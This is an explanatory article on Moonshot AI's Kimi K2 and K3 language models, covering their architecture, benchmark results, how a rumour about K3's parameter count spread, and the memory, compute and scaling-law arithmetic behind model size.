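# The reported plan for Kimi K3, a 2.5-trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI

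## What is Moonshot AI, and what had it built by spring 2026?

Kimi K3 is a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text how to continue any text it receives. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released it in July 2026. In late April, a claim had begun to circulate online that K3 would arrive in the third quarter with 2.5 trillion parameters, the learned numbers inside a model that developers usually count to describe its size. That would make it more than twice as large as any model Moonshot had published. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company had released four main versions of its previous model, Kimi K2, each with about one trillion parameters.

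### The company

Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, who knew each other from Tsinghua University, founded Moonshot in March 2023. The Wire China (2025) counts a fourth co-founder, Zhang Yutao, also from Tsinghua. Yang, the chief executive, finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in four years and worked at Google and Meta. He led the work on XLNet, a method of training language models whose paper has more than 10,000 citations. The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after the Pink Floyd album, and Kimi is Yang's English name. Moonshot's investors include Alibaba, Tencent, the delivery company Meituan and the venture firm HSG (Gordon, 2026, *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*).

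Moonshot launched its first product, the Kimi chatbot, in October 2023. Its selling point was that it accepted long input, up to 200,000 Chinese characters at first and two million five months later. The models behind it were closed, so people could use them only through Moonshot's own services. In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with models that anyone could download, and Kimi lost ground. According to The Wire China, Moonshot turned to open models after that.

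Since then, Moonshot has released its models as open weights, which means that the parameters can be downloaded under a licence that the developer sets. Anyone with enough hardware can run such a model or train it further. Open weights are not the same as open source, though Moonshot and many others use the two terms interchangeably. The K2 models carry a modified MIT licence. The standard version permits almost any use, and the modification requires products with very large audiences or revenues to credit the model. Willison (2025), in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, calls the result "not quite open source". The condition has not put developers off. Gordon reports that K2.5 and K2.6 caught on in Silicon Valley because they wrote code well for much less money than Anthropic's Claude, and in March 2026 the American company Cursor acknowledged that it had built its coding agent Composer 2 on K2.5.

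### How Kimi K2 is built

A parameter, or weight, is one of a model's adjustable values, which "determine how it processes and understands information" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). During training, the model predicts the next token in a text, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. As a rule of thumb, one token corresponds to about four Latin characters or one Chinese character.

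*Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on the model, gives the size of its main training run as 15.5 trillion tokens of text. The first K2's context window, the most tokens it could take into account at once, was 128,000 tokens, or roughly half a million Latin characters. Moonshot did most of the training on stretches of only 4,096 tokens and lengthened the window near the end.

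K2 is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every parameter is used to process every token. A mixture of experts divides most of its parameters among many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them at a time. Each token passes through K2's 61 layers in order, and all but one of these layers have 384 experts. In each of those layers, a small router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the 8 with the highest scores, which may differ from one token to the next, and combines their outputs. Each of those layers also has one additional expert that processes every token. The word "expert" is somewhat misleading, because nobody assigns the experts subjects; the division of labour emerges in training.

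The dimensions that Bai and colleagues publish show that nearly all of K2's parameters are in its experts. Each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. With 384 experts in each of 60 layers, that comes to 1.01 trillion of the model's 1.04 trillion parameters. Each token uses only nine experts per layer, which account for about 24 billion parameters. The other parts of the model that run for every token bring the number used per token to 32.6 billion.

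A model of this kind has two parameter counts. The total count includes every parameter the model stores, and the active count includes only those it uses to process one token. K2's active count is about 3 percent of its total. A headline figure such as "one trillion" normally refers to the total.

The total and active parameter counts can also move in opposite directions, as they did when Moonshot designed K2. Moonshot started from the published design of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters. It raised the number of experts per layer from 256 to 384, because in small trial runs a larger pool of experts lowered the model's error even when the number used for each token stayed the same. It also halved the number of attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, to reduce the computation needed for long inputs. K2 ended up with 54 percent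 more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 and 13 percent fewer active ones. This was the only time before K3 that Moonshot had chosen a size for a trillion-parameter model.

### Four versions at one size

TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model* reports that Moonshot released K2 on 11 July 2025. K2 came in a base version, which continues text, and an "instruct" version, trained further to follow requests. Neither reasoned at length before answering. Six days later, with only about 3,000 votes, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. A September update, K2 0905, doubled the context window to 256,000 tokens.

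K2 Thinking followed on 6 November. It reasons step by step before it answers, and it alternates this reasoning with tool calls, which are requests to outside programs such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model's documentation, says it can make 200 to 300 calls in a row while staying on task, where earlier models faltered after 30 to 50. The document lists the same architecture as in July, with one trillion total parameters, 32 billion of them active, and 384 experts, 8 of which are used per token. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students, K2 Thinking solved 94.5 percent of the problems without tools, up from 51 percent for K2 0905.

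The next version, K2.5, could process images as well as text. Willison (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, dates it to 27 January 2026 and notes that the earlier K2 models handled only text. Moonshot trained K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed images and text, which roughly doubled the model's total training data. It also added a 400-million-parameter component that converts images into a form the language model can use, increasing the model's size by less than 0.05%.

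K2.5 also brought the "agent swarm", in which one agent (a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps) splits a job into parts and passes them to as many as 100 sub-agents that run at the same time. Moonshot trained the coordinating agent with rewards for starting sub-agents and for completed subtasks, and phased both out during training until only the quality of the final result counted. On suitable tasks, the swarm cut running time by a factor of up to 4.5. The section on the swarm in Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, opens with the words "Scaling Out, Not Just Up", a fair description of the company's work since the summer.

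K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026, a week before the claim about K3 surfaced. According to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, it has the same architecture as K2.5, with a trillion parameters and a 256K context window, so operators can reuse their K2.5 set-up. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, is mostly about how long the model can keep working. The swarm grew to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. In one demonstration, K2.6 spent more than 12 hours and over 4,000 tool calls rewriting the software that runs a small language model on a Mac, and raised the small model's speed from about 15 to about 193 tokens per second. Moonshot AI chose which demonstrations to publish, so this one is better evidence of what K2.6 could do at its best than of its typical performance.

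The table compares the versions on two tests. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard academic questions, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in published software. Both scores are percentages.

| Version | Released | Total / active parameters | Context window | Humanity's Last Exam (text questions, with tools) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion / 32 billion | 128K | – | 65.8 |
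| K2 0905 | September 2025 | 1 trillion / 32 billion | 256K | 21.7 | 69.2 |
| K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 1 trillion / 32 billion | 256K | 44.9 | 71.3 |
| K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion / 32 billion | 256K | 51.8 | 76.8 |
| K2.6 | April 2026 | 1 trillion / 32 billion | 256K | 55.5 | 80.2 |

Moonshot took these measurements itself, and it changed its testing software and the models' token allowances between releases, so a gap of a point or two means little. The overall climb is more meaningful, and an independent testing firm, Artificial Analysis, also found an improvement from K2.5 to K2.6. Its *Kimi K2.6* (2026) reports that on the same set of office tasks, such as preparing presentations, K2.6 scored 1520 and K2.5 scored 1309 on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. K2.6 also made things up less often, with a "hallucination rate" of 39 percent on the firm's knowledge test,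 down from 65 percent for K2.5.

Moonshot thus improved its models for nine months through more data, further training and better use of tools, without changing their size. A K3 of 2.5 trillion parameters would be its first increase in model size since July 2025. An increase is more plausible for a K3 than for, say, a K2.7, because every K2 model descends from one base model, and a company can hardly change the number of experts in a finished model without redoing much of its training. It would more naturally change the size when training a new base model. But the name K3 is not evidence for 2.5 trillion parameters in particular.

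### Where Kimi stood in April 2026

On the day K2.6 came out, Artificial Analysis ranked it first among open-weight models. It scored 54 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests into one number. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had models that scored higher, all three at 57.

Moonshot soon had to share its lead among open-weight models. By 30 April, K2.6 was tied for first place with MiMo V2.5 Pro, from the phone maker Xiaomi, in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro was two points behind, and the ten highest-scoring open-weight models all came from Chinese developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had meanwhile raised the highest overall score to 60, six points above the best open models. That gap was still much smaller than a year earlier, when the best open model had scored 22 and the best closed one about 35.

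The index slightly understated how far the open models trailed, because the gap was wider on the hardest tests. K2.6 and its two closest open rivals solved between 4 and 12 percent of research-level physics problems, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.5. They completed 43 to 46 percent of difficult programming tasks in a command-line terminal, compared with 61 percent for GPT-5.5.

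## What was reported about Kimi K3, and who said it?

The earliest known source for the claim about K3 is an anonymous account on X called 日常焦虑帝, roughly "Daily Anxiety Emperor". A monitoring service named Beating picked up the account's post, and BlockBeats, a Chinese news outlet that mostly covers cryptocurrency, relayed Beating's report. The claim then appeared in the news feed of KuCoin, a cryptocurrency exchange, and on blogs. It was circulating by 27 April 2026 and continued to circulate in May.

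According to the April version of this pre-release report, K3 would come out in the third quarter of 2026 with more than 2.5 trillion parameters. Its context window had reportedly gone far beyond one million tokens in internal tests, compared with 256,000 for K2.6, but it was uncertain whether the public would get a window that long. Computing power, not technique, was reportedly holding Moonshot back.

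Outsiders could check the release date and size as soon as the model came out. The other claims were harder to test because nobody outside Moonshot could see its internal trials, and the report would be equally consistent with a shorter or longer context window in the public version.

### One post, many copies

BlockBeats and KuCoin both relayed the same anonymous post, so their reports did not add a second source. Readers in April could not tell whether the post was a leak or a guess. Its anonymity did not make the claim false, since people who work for AI companies or supply them do sometimes leak plans, and they have good reasons to hide their names.

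No Moonshot announcement has been found that the post could be based on. No report of the figure from April or May 2026 has been found from LatePost, the South China Morning Post, Reuters or The Information either, and these outlets were the most likely to have checked it with people at the company. LatePost, a Chinese technology news outlet, had reported on an internal letter by Moonshot's chief executive four months earlier.

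Such outlets do cover stories of this kind. Before K3 came out, Reuters reported that another Chinese company, MiniMax, was developing a 2.7-trillion-parameter model for release as early as the third quarter. Reuters mentioned that report in its article on K3's launch, which the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo ran as *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. The lack of a comparable story about K3 is still only weak evidence against the claim, because newsrooms usually don't print rumours they cannot confirm.

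### How the rumour turned into a plan

The April version gave K3's size as "exceeding 2.5 trillion" parameters, which is only a lower limit. Later versions dropped "exceeding" and stated the figure with much less doubt.

*Kimi K3 Arrives Q3 with 2.5 Trillion Parameters*, a post by the blogger AI Explorer, says K3 is "slated" for the third quarter with 2.5 trillion parameters and presents both details as settled. It then imagines a three-way contest between K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 (Wenxin in Chinese). The post doesn't mention the X account, Beating or BlockBeats. It also leaves out the long context window and the shortage of computing power, the parts of the April report that made the plan sound uncertain. It includes a line in quotation marks about what K3 "is trying" to do to its competitors without naming a speaker, and a hasty reader could easily take that line for a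 statement by Moonshot.

By July, the source also sounded more authoritative. ChinaTechNews' *What Does the Latest Development from China's Moonshot AI Mean for Competitors?* (2026), written just after the launch, refers to the people who had expected a 2.5-trillion-parameter model in the third quarter as "trade trackers". The article names none of them, and an anonymous X account may have been the only one.

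The missing word also affected coverage of the launch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fits the April wording of "more than 2.5 trillion" but not a flat 2.5 trillion. ChinaTechNews, working from the flat figure, said that K3 was larger than expected.

### What Moonshot itself had said about K3

K3 was already publicly known before April. Moonshot's staff had been talking about the model by name since November 2025, in two public question sessions. Yang Zhilin, the chief executive, reportedly also wrote about it to employees, and in March 2026 he gave a talk on the company's next architecture. Some of these statements can be attributed to the company much more firmly than others.

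The November session took place on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own hardware. Moonshot AI later published its own summary, *Kimi Founder's AMA Recap*, so there is little doubt about the wording. According to the recap, a user asked whether the next flagship model would use Kimi Delta Attention, or KDA. KDA makes attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, more efficient on long texts by using a fixed-size memory instead of one that grows with every token.

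The team replied that models combining KDA with conventional attention had done better in like-for-like comparisons than models with conventional attention alone. It said the combined models were also faster and cheaper, which let Moonshot train more quickly and serve more users. The team then wrote, "It is likely that related ideas will be employed in K3." This did not commit Moonshot to using KDA itself, since "related ideas" could mean other methods and "likely" allowed for a change of plan.

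The press was less cautious at the time. TMTPost's *China's Moonshot AI Unveils Kimi K2 Thinking to Take on GPT-5*, an article about the November model, described KDA as already "slated" for K3, the word AI Explorer later used for the 2.5 trillion parameters. The TMTPost article also wrongly expanded KDA as "Kernel Attention Dual Architecture". TMTPost turned out to be right that K3 would use KDA, but Moonshot's staff had not promised it.

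Another user in the November session asked about a one-million-token context window. The team answered that Moonshot had already built one but had found it too expensive to offer to users at the time. They said they would return to longer windows later.

### The letter of December 2025

Yang's internal letter is dated 31 December 2025, and LatePost reported on it the same day. Moonshot declined to comment, according to *China's Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round*, a South China Morning Post article reprinted by The Star in Malaysia. The letter is therefore attributed to the company's chief executive, which is weaker than a public statement. It is still far better attested than the April post because it has a named author and a date, and the Chinese business magazine Caixin also treated it as genuine in *Moonshot AI Rules Out Quick IPO After Raising $500 Million* (2026).

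Two short news items are the main sources for what it contained about K3. According to TechNode (2025), Yang wrote that newly raised money would pay for more GPUs, the chips used to train language models, to speed up K3's training. The goal was to match the world's best models by 2026. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development* also reports that the money would go to computing capacity and K3. Neither item gives the number of chips, the amount of computation for the training run or a parameter count.

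The exact wording of these summaries may not be reliable, because they cover the same letter but disagree about who said what. The Star quotes the letter as saying that Moonshot was in no rush to sell shares on the stock market, while The Decoder attributes the same point to an insider and TechNode attributes it to unnamed sources. The phrase "match global frontier capabilities" may well be a loose rendering too.

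### The second Reddit session

Two days after the release of K2.5 in January 2026, three members of the Moonshot team returned to r/LocalLLaMA for three hours. An unsigned article, *Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is 'open,' 595GB, and built for agent swarms*, describes the session at length. One team member wrote that Kimi Linear, which combines KDA with conventional attention, would likely be part of K3, along with "other optimizations". Another predicted that K3 would be "much, if not 10x, better than K2.5".

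The "10x" is the closest anyone at Moonshot came to giving a figure for K3 before the launch. It refers to quality, and the article mentions no test on which K3 was supposed to be ten times better. It cannot be converted into a parameter count, because K2 Thinking had nearly doubled K2 0905's AIME score with the same number of parameters.

The team did discuss the size of a different model that day. Many users complained that they could not run K2.5, which is a download of roughly 595 gigabytes. One asked for a version with around 100 billion parameters, and the team suggested 200 or 300 billion as a compromise.

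Some of the answers seem to point away from a much larger K3. A user asked whether scaling, or improving models by making everything about them bigger, had reached its limits. A team member replied that good data was growing more slowly than computing power, so more training of the usual kind on internet text would bring smaller gains. The team was more hopeful about agent swarms and about reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers or actions and receives rewards for good ones. The article's writer, rather than the team, concluded that future progress would not come simply from "more parameters". In the quoted answers, the team talks about data and training, and nobody rules out a larger model.

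When asked in the same session about the gap in computing power between Moonshot and American companies with far more chips, a team member answered, "The gap is not closing I would say." Another added that "innovation loves constraints".

### The talk of March 2026

In March 2026 Yang spoke at GTC, the annual conference of the chip maker Nvidia. His talk, "How We Scaled Kimi K2.5", was officially about Moonshot's existing model. GMT8 Press' *Yang Zhilin disclosed Kimi's technical route at GTC* (2026) summarised it on 18 March. Yang argued that better models would require developers to rebuild some basic components that the field had long taken for granted. He described Moonshot's progress in token efficiency (learning more from the same amount of text), long context and agent swarms, and did not include the number of parameters among these areas.

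*Why Kimi Built a World-Class LLM* (Hamamoto, 2026) retells the talk in detail. Near the end, in the part relevant to K3, Yang said that Moonshot had just published a report on its "next-generation architecture", and he presented Attention Residuals (AttnRes), a method that K2.5 did not use. It lets each layer of a model draw selectively on earlier layers.

Writing in July, with the finished model available for comparison, Hamamoto recommends the talk as, in effect, an explanation of K3. That is fair in hindsight, since K3 uses both KDA and AttnRes, but the passages quoted from Yang refer to the next generation without naming K3. There is some evidence that people made the connection at the time. On 17 March, GMT8 Press' *Kimi's release of technical report receives praise from Musk* (2026) reported that the industry saw AttnRes as an early look at the next generation of models.

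AttnRes didn't indicate K3's size either. The result GMT8 Press reported came from a 48-billion-parameter model, about one fiftieth the size of a 2.5-trillion-parameter one. Companies routinely try new methods on small models first because failures there cost much less, so the size of a test model is weak evidence of the final model's size.

None of the known statements by Moonshot or its staff before July 2026 gives a parameter count for K3.

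### Which of the April claims were new?

The table sets the five claims beside what Moonshot's people had already said, or had reportedly said.

| April 2026 claim | Earlier statement |
|---|---|
| Release in the third quarter | No date. Yang's letter reportedly aimed to match the best models by 2026 |
| More than 2.5 trillion parameters | None |
| Internal tests far beyond one million tokens | November 2025: Moonshot had already built a one-million-token window |
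| Public access to that length uncertain | November 2025: one million tokens was too expensive to offer |
| Computing power is the bottleneck, not technique | January 2026: the gap in computing power was not closing |

Anyone who had followed the two Reddit sessions could have written most of the last three rows without knowing anyone at Moonshot. The phrases "far beyond" and "not technique" do go further than what the team said in November. The second also fits the public record rather badly, because technique had been an obstacle too, at least for a while. In January a team member said that Moonshot had rushed to put Kimi Linear into its previous generation of models. The design failed once the test models reached a certain size, and the team needed months of debugging to make it work.

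The post was correct about context length and computing power, but those details were already public in substance. They are therefore weak evidence of inside knowledge and give little reason to believe the post about the model's size.

The release date and the size were new, but a well-informed outsider could have guessed both. According to reports of the letter, K3 was meant to compete with the best models of 2026, so it had to come out that year. Moonshot had released K2.6 on 20 April, so another major release before the end of June was rather unlikely. That left the third and fourth quarters, and a third-quarter release would come about a year after K2.

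The size was harder to guess, since Moonshot had never published a model with much more than one trillion parameters. But someone who assumed that Moonshot wanted to build the largest model in China could have arrived at "more than 2.5 trillion" by rounding up from the size of Baidu's Ernie 5.0. ChinaTechNews reports that Ernie 5.0 has 2.4 trillion parameters, more than any other Chinese model it mentions from before K3. The Reuters article in Prothom Alo leaves Ernie out and gives the previous Chinese record as 1.6 trillion.

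## What does a size of 2.5 trillion parameters mean in memory and computation?

The April claim gave only one measure of K3's size, the total number of parameters. That is enough to estimate how much memory the model would take up, because a computer has to store every parameter. It is much less useful for estimating computation, which depends mainly on how many parameters are active for each token, a number the pre-release report didn't give.

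### Memory for the parameters

The memory that a model's parameters take up is a simple product:

memory in bytes = total parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 16 bits each, a common precision for training, 2.5 trillion parameters take up 5 trillion bytes, or 5 terabytes (TB). The table also shows how many Nvidia H200 GPUs, with 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory each, would be needed to hold the parameters alone.

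| Bits per parameter | Memory for 2.5 trillion parameters | Minimum number of H200s |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 TB | 36 |
| 8 | 2.5 TB | 18 |
| 4 | 1.25 TB | 9 |

In a mixture of experts, the router may choose any expert for the next token, so operators typically keep all the experts in the GPUs' fast memory (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026, *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*).

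Training a model takes more memory than running it. According to *Kimi K2*, Moonshot stored each parameter at 16 bits during training, along with a 32-bit running total of the corrections to it. That makes six bytes per parameter, or about 6 TB for K2, which Moonshot spread over groups of 256 GPUs. With 2.5 trillion parameters, the same arrangement would take 15 TB, or 59 GB on each GPU. The H800s that Moonshot used for K2 have only 80 GB each, and K2's training was already short of space, so Moonshot had to move some intermediate results to the servers' ordinary memory. A model of 2.5 trillion parameters would probably have needed larger groups of GPUs.

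### Quantization

Quantization means storing numbers with fewer bits and therefore less precisely. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, while a 4-bit number has only 16. To limit the loss of precision, developers divide the parameters into small groups and store one scaling factor per group.

Moonshot AI chose a 4-bit format called MXFP4 for K3, in which each group of 32 parameters shares a scaling factor. The format can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the negatives of these numbers. If a group's scaling factor is 1/64 and one of its parameters is 0.05, dividing 0.05 by 1/64 gives 3.2, which the format rounds to 3. The model then calculates with 3/64, or about 0.047. Each scaling factor takes 8 bits, which adds a quarter of a bit per parameter.

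Storing parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts memory use by almost three quarters. It also saves time, because a GPU has to read the active parameters from memory before calculating with them, and 4-bit numbers take less time to read.

Lower precision reduces accuracy, but often only slightly. Lee and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of Kimi K2.5's experts in which the numbers passing through the experts also had only 4 bits. The average score on six standard tests fell from 82.4 to 81.9 percent. K2.5 may be a favourable case, since Moonshot had already released it in another 4-bit format. The average for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B fell from 80.3 to 79.0 percent, mostly because its score on one test, of school mathematics problems, fell from 85.1 to 78.9 percent.

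Developers can reduce the errors caused by rounding with quantization-aware training, in which the model uses rounded parameters as it trains and learns to compensate for them. Moonshot AI did this for K3 in the later stages of training, after the model had learned from its main body of text.

### Why nine GPUs would not be enough

The minimum of nine H200s assumes exactly 4 bits per parameter, but real model files are larger because they include the scaling factors and developers usually leave some parts of the model at higher precision. According to the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, only the experts that K3's router chooses among have 4-bit parameters. At exactly 4 bits, K2.5's 1.04 trillion parameters would take up 520 GB, but the released version takes up about 595 GB, or 14 percent more. With the same overhead, a 2.5-trillion-parameter model would take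 up about 1.43 TB, which is more than ten H200s can hold.

The GPUs also need room for calculations in progress and for the KV cache, which stores data about earlier tokens. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) says the cache gets whatever GPU memory is left after the parameters and calculations. If the parameters filled the GPUs, the operator could not serve any users.

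Servers for this kind of work usually have eight GPUs, so an operator who needs eleven will probably use sixteen. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of another program for running language models, gives 16 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or two servers, as the minimum for K3, although the model's parameters alone would just fit on eight. At exactly 4 bits each, the 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 TB, and eight B200s have 1.44 TB of memory.

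Companies that serve many users need more chips than it takes to hold the parameters. Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) with fast connections between them. The research group Epoch AI, in *Is a compute crunch coming*, assumed racks of 72 linked GPUs when it modelled a service based on K2.6, whose parameters would fit on five H200 GPUs.

The vLLM guide describes the trade-off behind such choices. Splitting each calculation among a few GPUs gets text to each user quickly but leaves little memory for the caches of many users, so the system produces less text overall. Spreading the experts over many GPUs raises the total output, but the GPUs then have to exchange a lot of data for every token, and the network can slow each user's answer.

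### Computation per token

To process a token, a model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum. That takes about two arithmetic operations, or 2 FLOP, per active parameter. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the same ratio for many types of layer. K2 has 32 billion active parameters, so it needs about 64 billion FLOP per token.

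Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing it. After the model has made its prediction, the training algorithm goes back through the layers and makes two calculations for each one: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's input. Each calculation costs about as much as the original pass through the layer. Epoch AI accordingly puts the usual cost of the backward pass at twice that of the forward pass. Together they come to about 6 FLOP per active parameter:

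training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For K2's main training run, this gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

We can compare the rule with a hardware budget for A.X K1, a mixture-of-experts model from the South Korean company SK Telecom. A.X K1 has 33 billion active parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom planned to use 1,024 H200 GPUs for 75 days and expected each to perform 384 trillion FLOP per second, which comes to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two figures are reasonably close, given that the second was a plan and SK Telecom later added more GPUs.

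The rule is less accurate for long inputs because it counts only calculations that involve parameters. Attention also compares tokens with one another, and those comparisons become a larger share of the computation as the input grows. Bai and colleagues calculated that giving K2 128 attention heads instead of 64 would have increased the computation for a 128,000-token input by 83 percent, although it would hardly have changed the total parameter count. Leaving out these comparisons matters less for K2's training, which used mostly short stretches of text.

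### What the April claim left open

K2 uses 3.1 percent of its parameters for each token. At the same share, a model with 2.5 trillion parameters would use about 77 billion per token. That was a reasonable first guess for K3, but Moonshot could choose a different share.

A.X K1 has half as many total parameters as K2 but slightly more active ones, so its active share is 6.4 percent. A 2.5-trillion-parameter model with that share would use about 160 billion parameters per token. Moonshot could also have kept the active count at 32 billion and put all the additional parameters into experts that are inactive for most tokens. It did something similar when it designed K2.

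The table applies the two formulas to these three cases. The smaller amount of training data matches K2's main run, and the larger is roughly K2.5's total.

| Assumed active parameters | Computation per token | Training on 15.5 trillion tokens | Training on 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 64 billion FLOP | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 77 billion | 154 billion FLOP | 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
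| 160 billion | 320 billion FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

All six training runs would produce a 2.5-trillion-parameter model, but the largest run would take almost ten times as much computation as the smallest. At the speed SK Telecom expected from its H200s, 1,024 of them would need about 88 days for the smallest run and more than two years for the largest. Some of the runs would use more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in European Union law, and others would use less.

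The bottom row was probably the least realistic. Lee and colleagues give a range of 32 to 104 billion active parameters for recent large open-weight models, and K3 is the model with 104 billion.

### Ability, speed and price

A model's total parameter count is most clearly connected to its factual knowledge, because a model that answers from memory has to store the facts in its parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this connection to estimate models' sizes from how many factual questions they answer correctly. It estimated 682 billion parameters for the original K2 and 1.4 trillion for K2.5 with reasoning, although both models have about one trillion. K2.5's estimate was twice as large even though its accuracy was only five percentage points higher, at 74 percent against 69. Both estimates are still roughly right, so a total of 2.5 trillion would have been some reason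 to expect a more knowledgeable model.

The total parameter count is a poorer guide to other abilities, since the Kimi K2 versions kept improving at the same size. SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored over 30 percentage points higher than its predecessor, A.X K1, on some tests, though it had the same active parameter count and trained on fewer tokens. Its total grew by a third, to 688 billion, but the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the more efficient learning to better processing of the training data.

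Speed depends on the number of active parameters, the hardware and the software. The vLLM developers ran K3 on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, and it produced 118 tokens per second for a single user. Speculative decoding raised this to 370 on the same number of GPUs. In this technique, a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single step, which takes less time than writing them one by one. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per step in programming and similar tasks, and about 2.6 in creative writing.

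Prices are even harder to derive from size. *Born To Be Agentic*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists K2's prices as $0.60 per million tokens of input and $2.50 per million tokens of output. Moonshot AI launched K3 at $3.00 and $15.00. Output became six times as expensive, while the total parameter count grew 2.7-fold and the active count a little more than threefold. The price of input that the service has recently processed and can reuse only doubled, from $0.15 to $0.30. Moonshot doesn't explain how it set these prices, which presumably also reflect its profit margin and what competitors charge.

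## Why make the model so much larger?

Moonshot's experiments had given it a reason to add parameters as early as 2025. While designing K2, the company trained a series of small models to decide how many experts each layer should have. Each model's router picked 8 experts per token from a pool that ranged from 64 to 512 across the series, and one more expert ran for every token. Larger pools increased the total number of parameters but left the computation per token the same.

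Moonshot compared the models by validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. The loss fell each time Moonshot enlarged the pool of experts. The table, with figures from *Kimi K2*, shows how much training computation each design needed to reach a loss of 1.5. Sparsity is the number of experts in the pool divided by the number used per token.

| Sparsity | Experts in the pool | Computation needed, relative to sparsity 48 |
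|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 1.69 |
| 16 | 128 | 1.39 |
| 32 | 256 | 1.15 |
| 48 | 384 | 1 |

Between sparsity 8 and 32, each doubling of the pool of experts saved 17 to 18 percent of the computation but nearly doubled the memory that the parameters take up.

The loss was still falling at a sparsity of 64, the highest tested. Moonshot chose 48 for K2 to balance performance and cost, because more experts make the infrastructure more complicated. At a sparsity of 64 and with the same dimensions, K2 would have had 1.38 trillion parameters instead of 1.04 trillion.

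Reaching 2.5 trillion parameters the same way would have required about 940 experts per layer and a sparsity of about 117, almost twice the highest level that Moonshot tested. The experiments were also small, at roughly 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP each. K2's main training run used about 3,000 times as much compute as the largest of them.

According to Moonshot AI, K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, a sparsity of 56. It activates 104 billion parameters, or 3.7 percent of its total, a slightly larger share than K2's 3.1 percent. The sparsity experiments explain why Moonshot gave K2 so many experts, but they can't explain on their own why K3 should have more than twice as many total and active parameters.

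### What other scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data and its training computation. Researchers train many small models, look for a formula that matches the results, and use it to predict how larger models will do. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, did this with 446 experiments, mostly on models of 133 million to 3.4 billion parameters, and checked the formula on models of up to 9 billion. For K2's arrangement of nine active experts, one of which runs for every token, their formula comes to:

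loss ≈ 1.82 + 40.0 / N^0.238 + 31.1 / Nₐ^0.238 + 0.087 × Nₐ/N + 27,129 / D^0.469

Here N is the total number of parameters, Nₐ the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.82 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data. The term with Nₐ/N penalizes using too large a share of the model at once. This penalty arises because, if N and the number of active experts are fixed, a developer can raise Nₐ only by having fewer, bigger experts.

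The table shows the formula's results for K2 and three larger designs, assuming each is trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as K2 was. A 2.5-trillion-parameter model would use 77 billion parameters per token if it activated the same share of its parameters as K2.

| Design | Total parameters | Active parameters | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 1.990 |
| Larger total only | 2.5 trillion | 32.6 billion | 1.978 |
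| Larger active count only | 1.04 trillion | 77 billion | 1.976 |
| Both larger | 2.5 trillion | 77 billion | 1.962 |

By this formula, raising the total alone lowers the loss about as much as raising the active count alone, but raising the total takes more memory while raising the active count takes more computation. Doubling the training data instead would lower the loss only to 1.985. These figures are only a rough guide, because a 2.5-trillion-parameter model is almost 280 times the size of the largest one on which Zhao and colleagues checked the formula.

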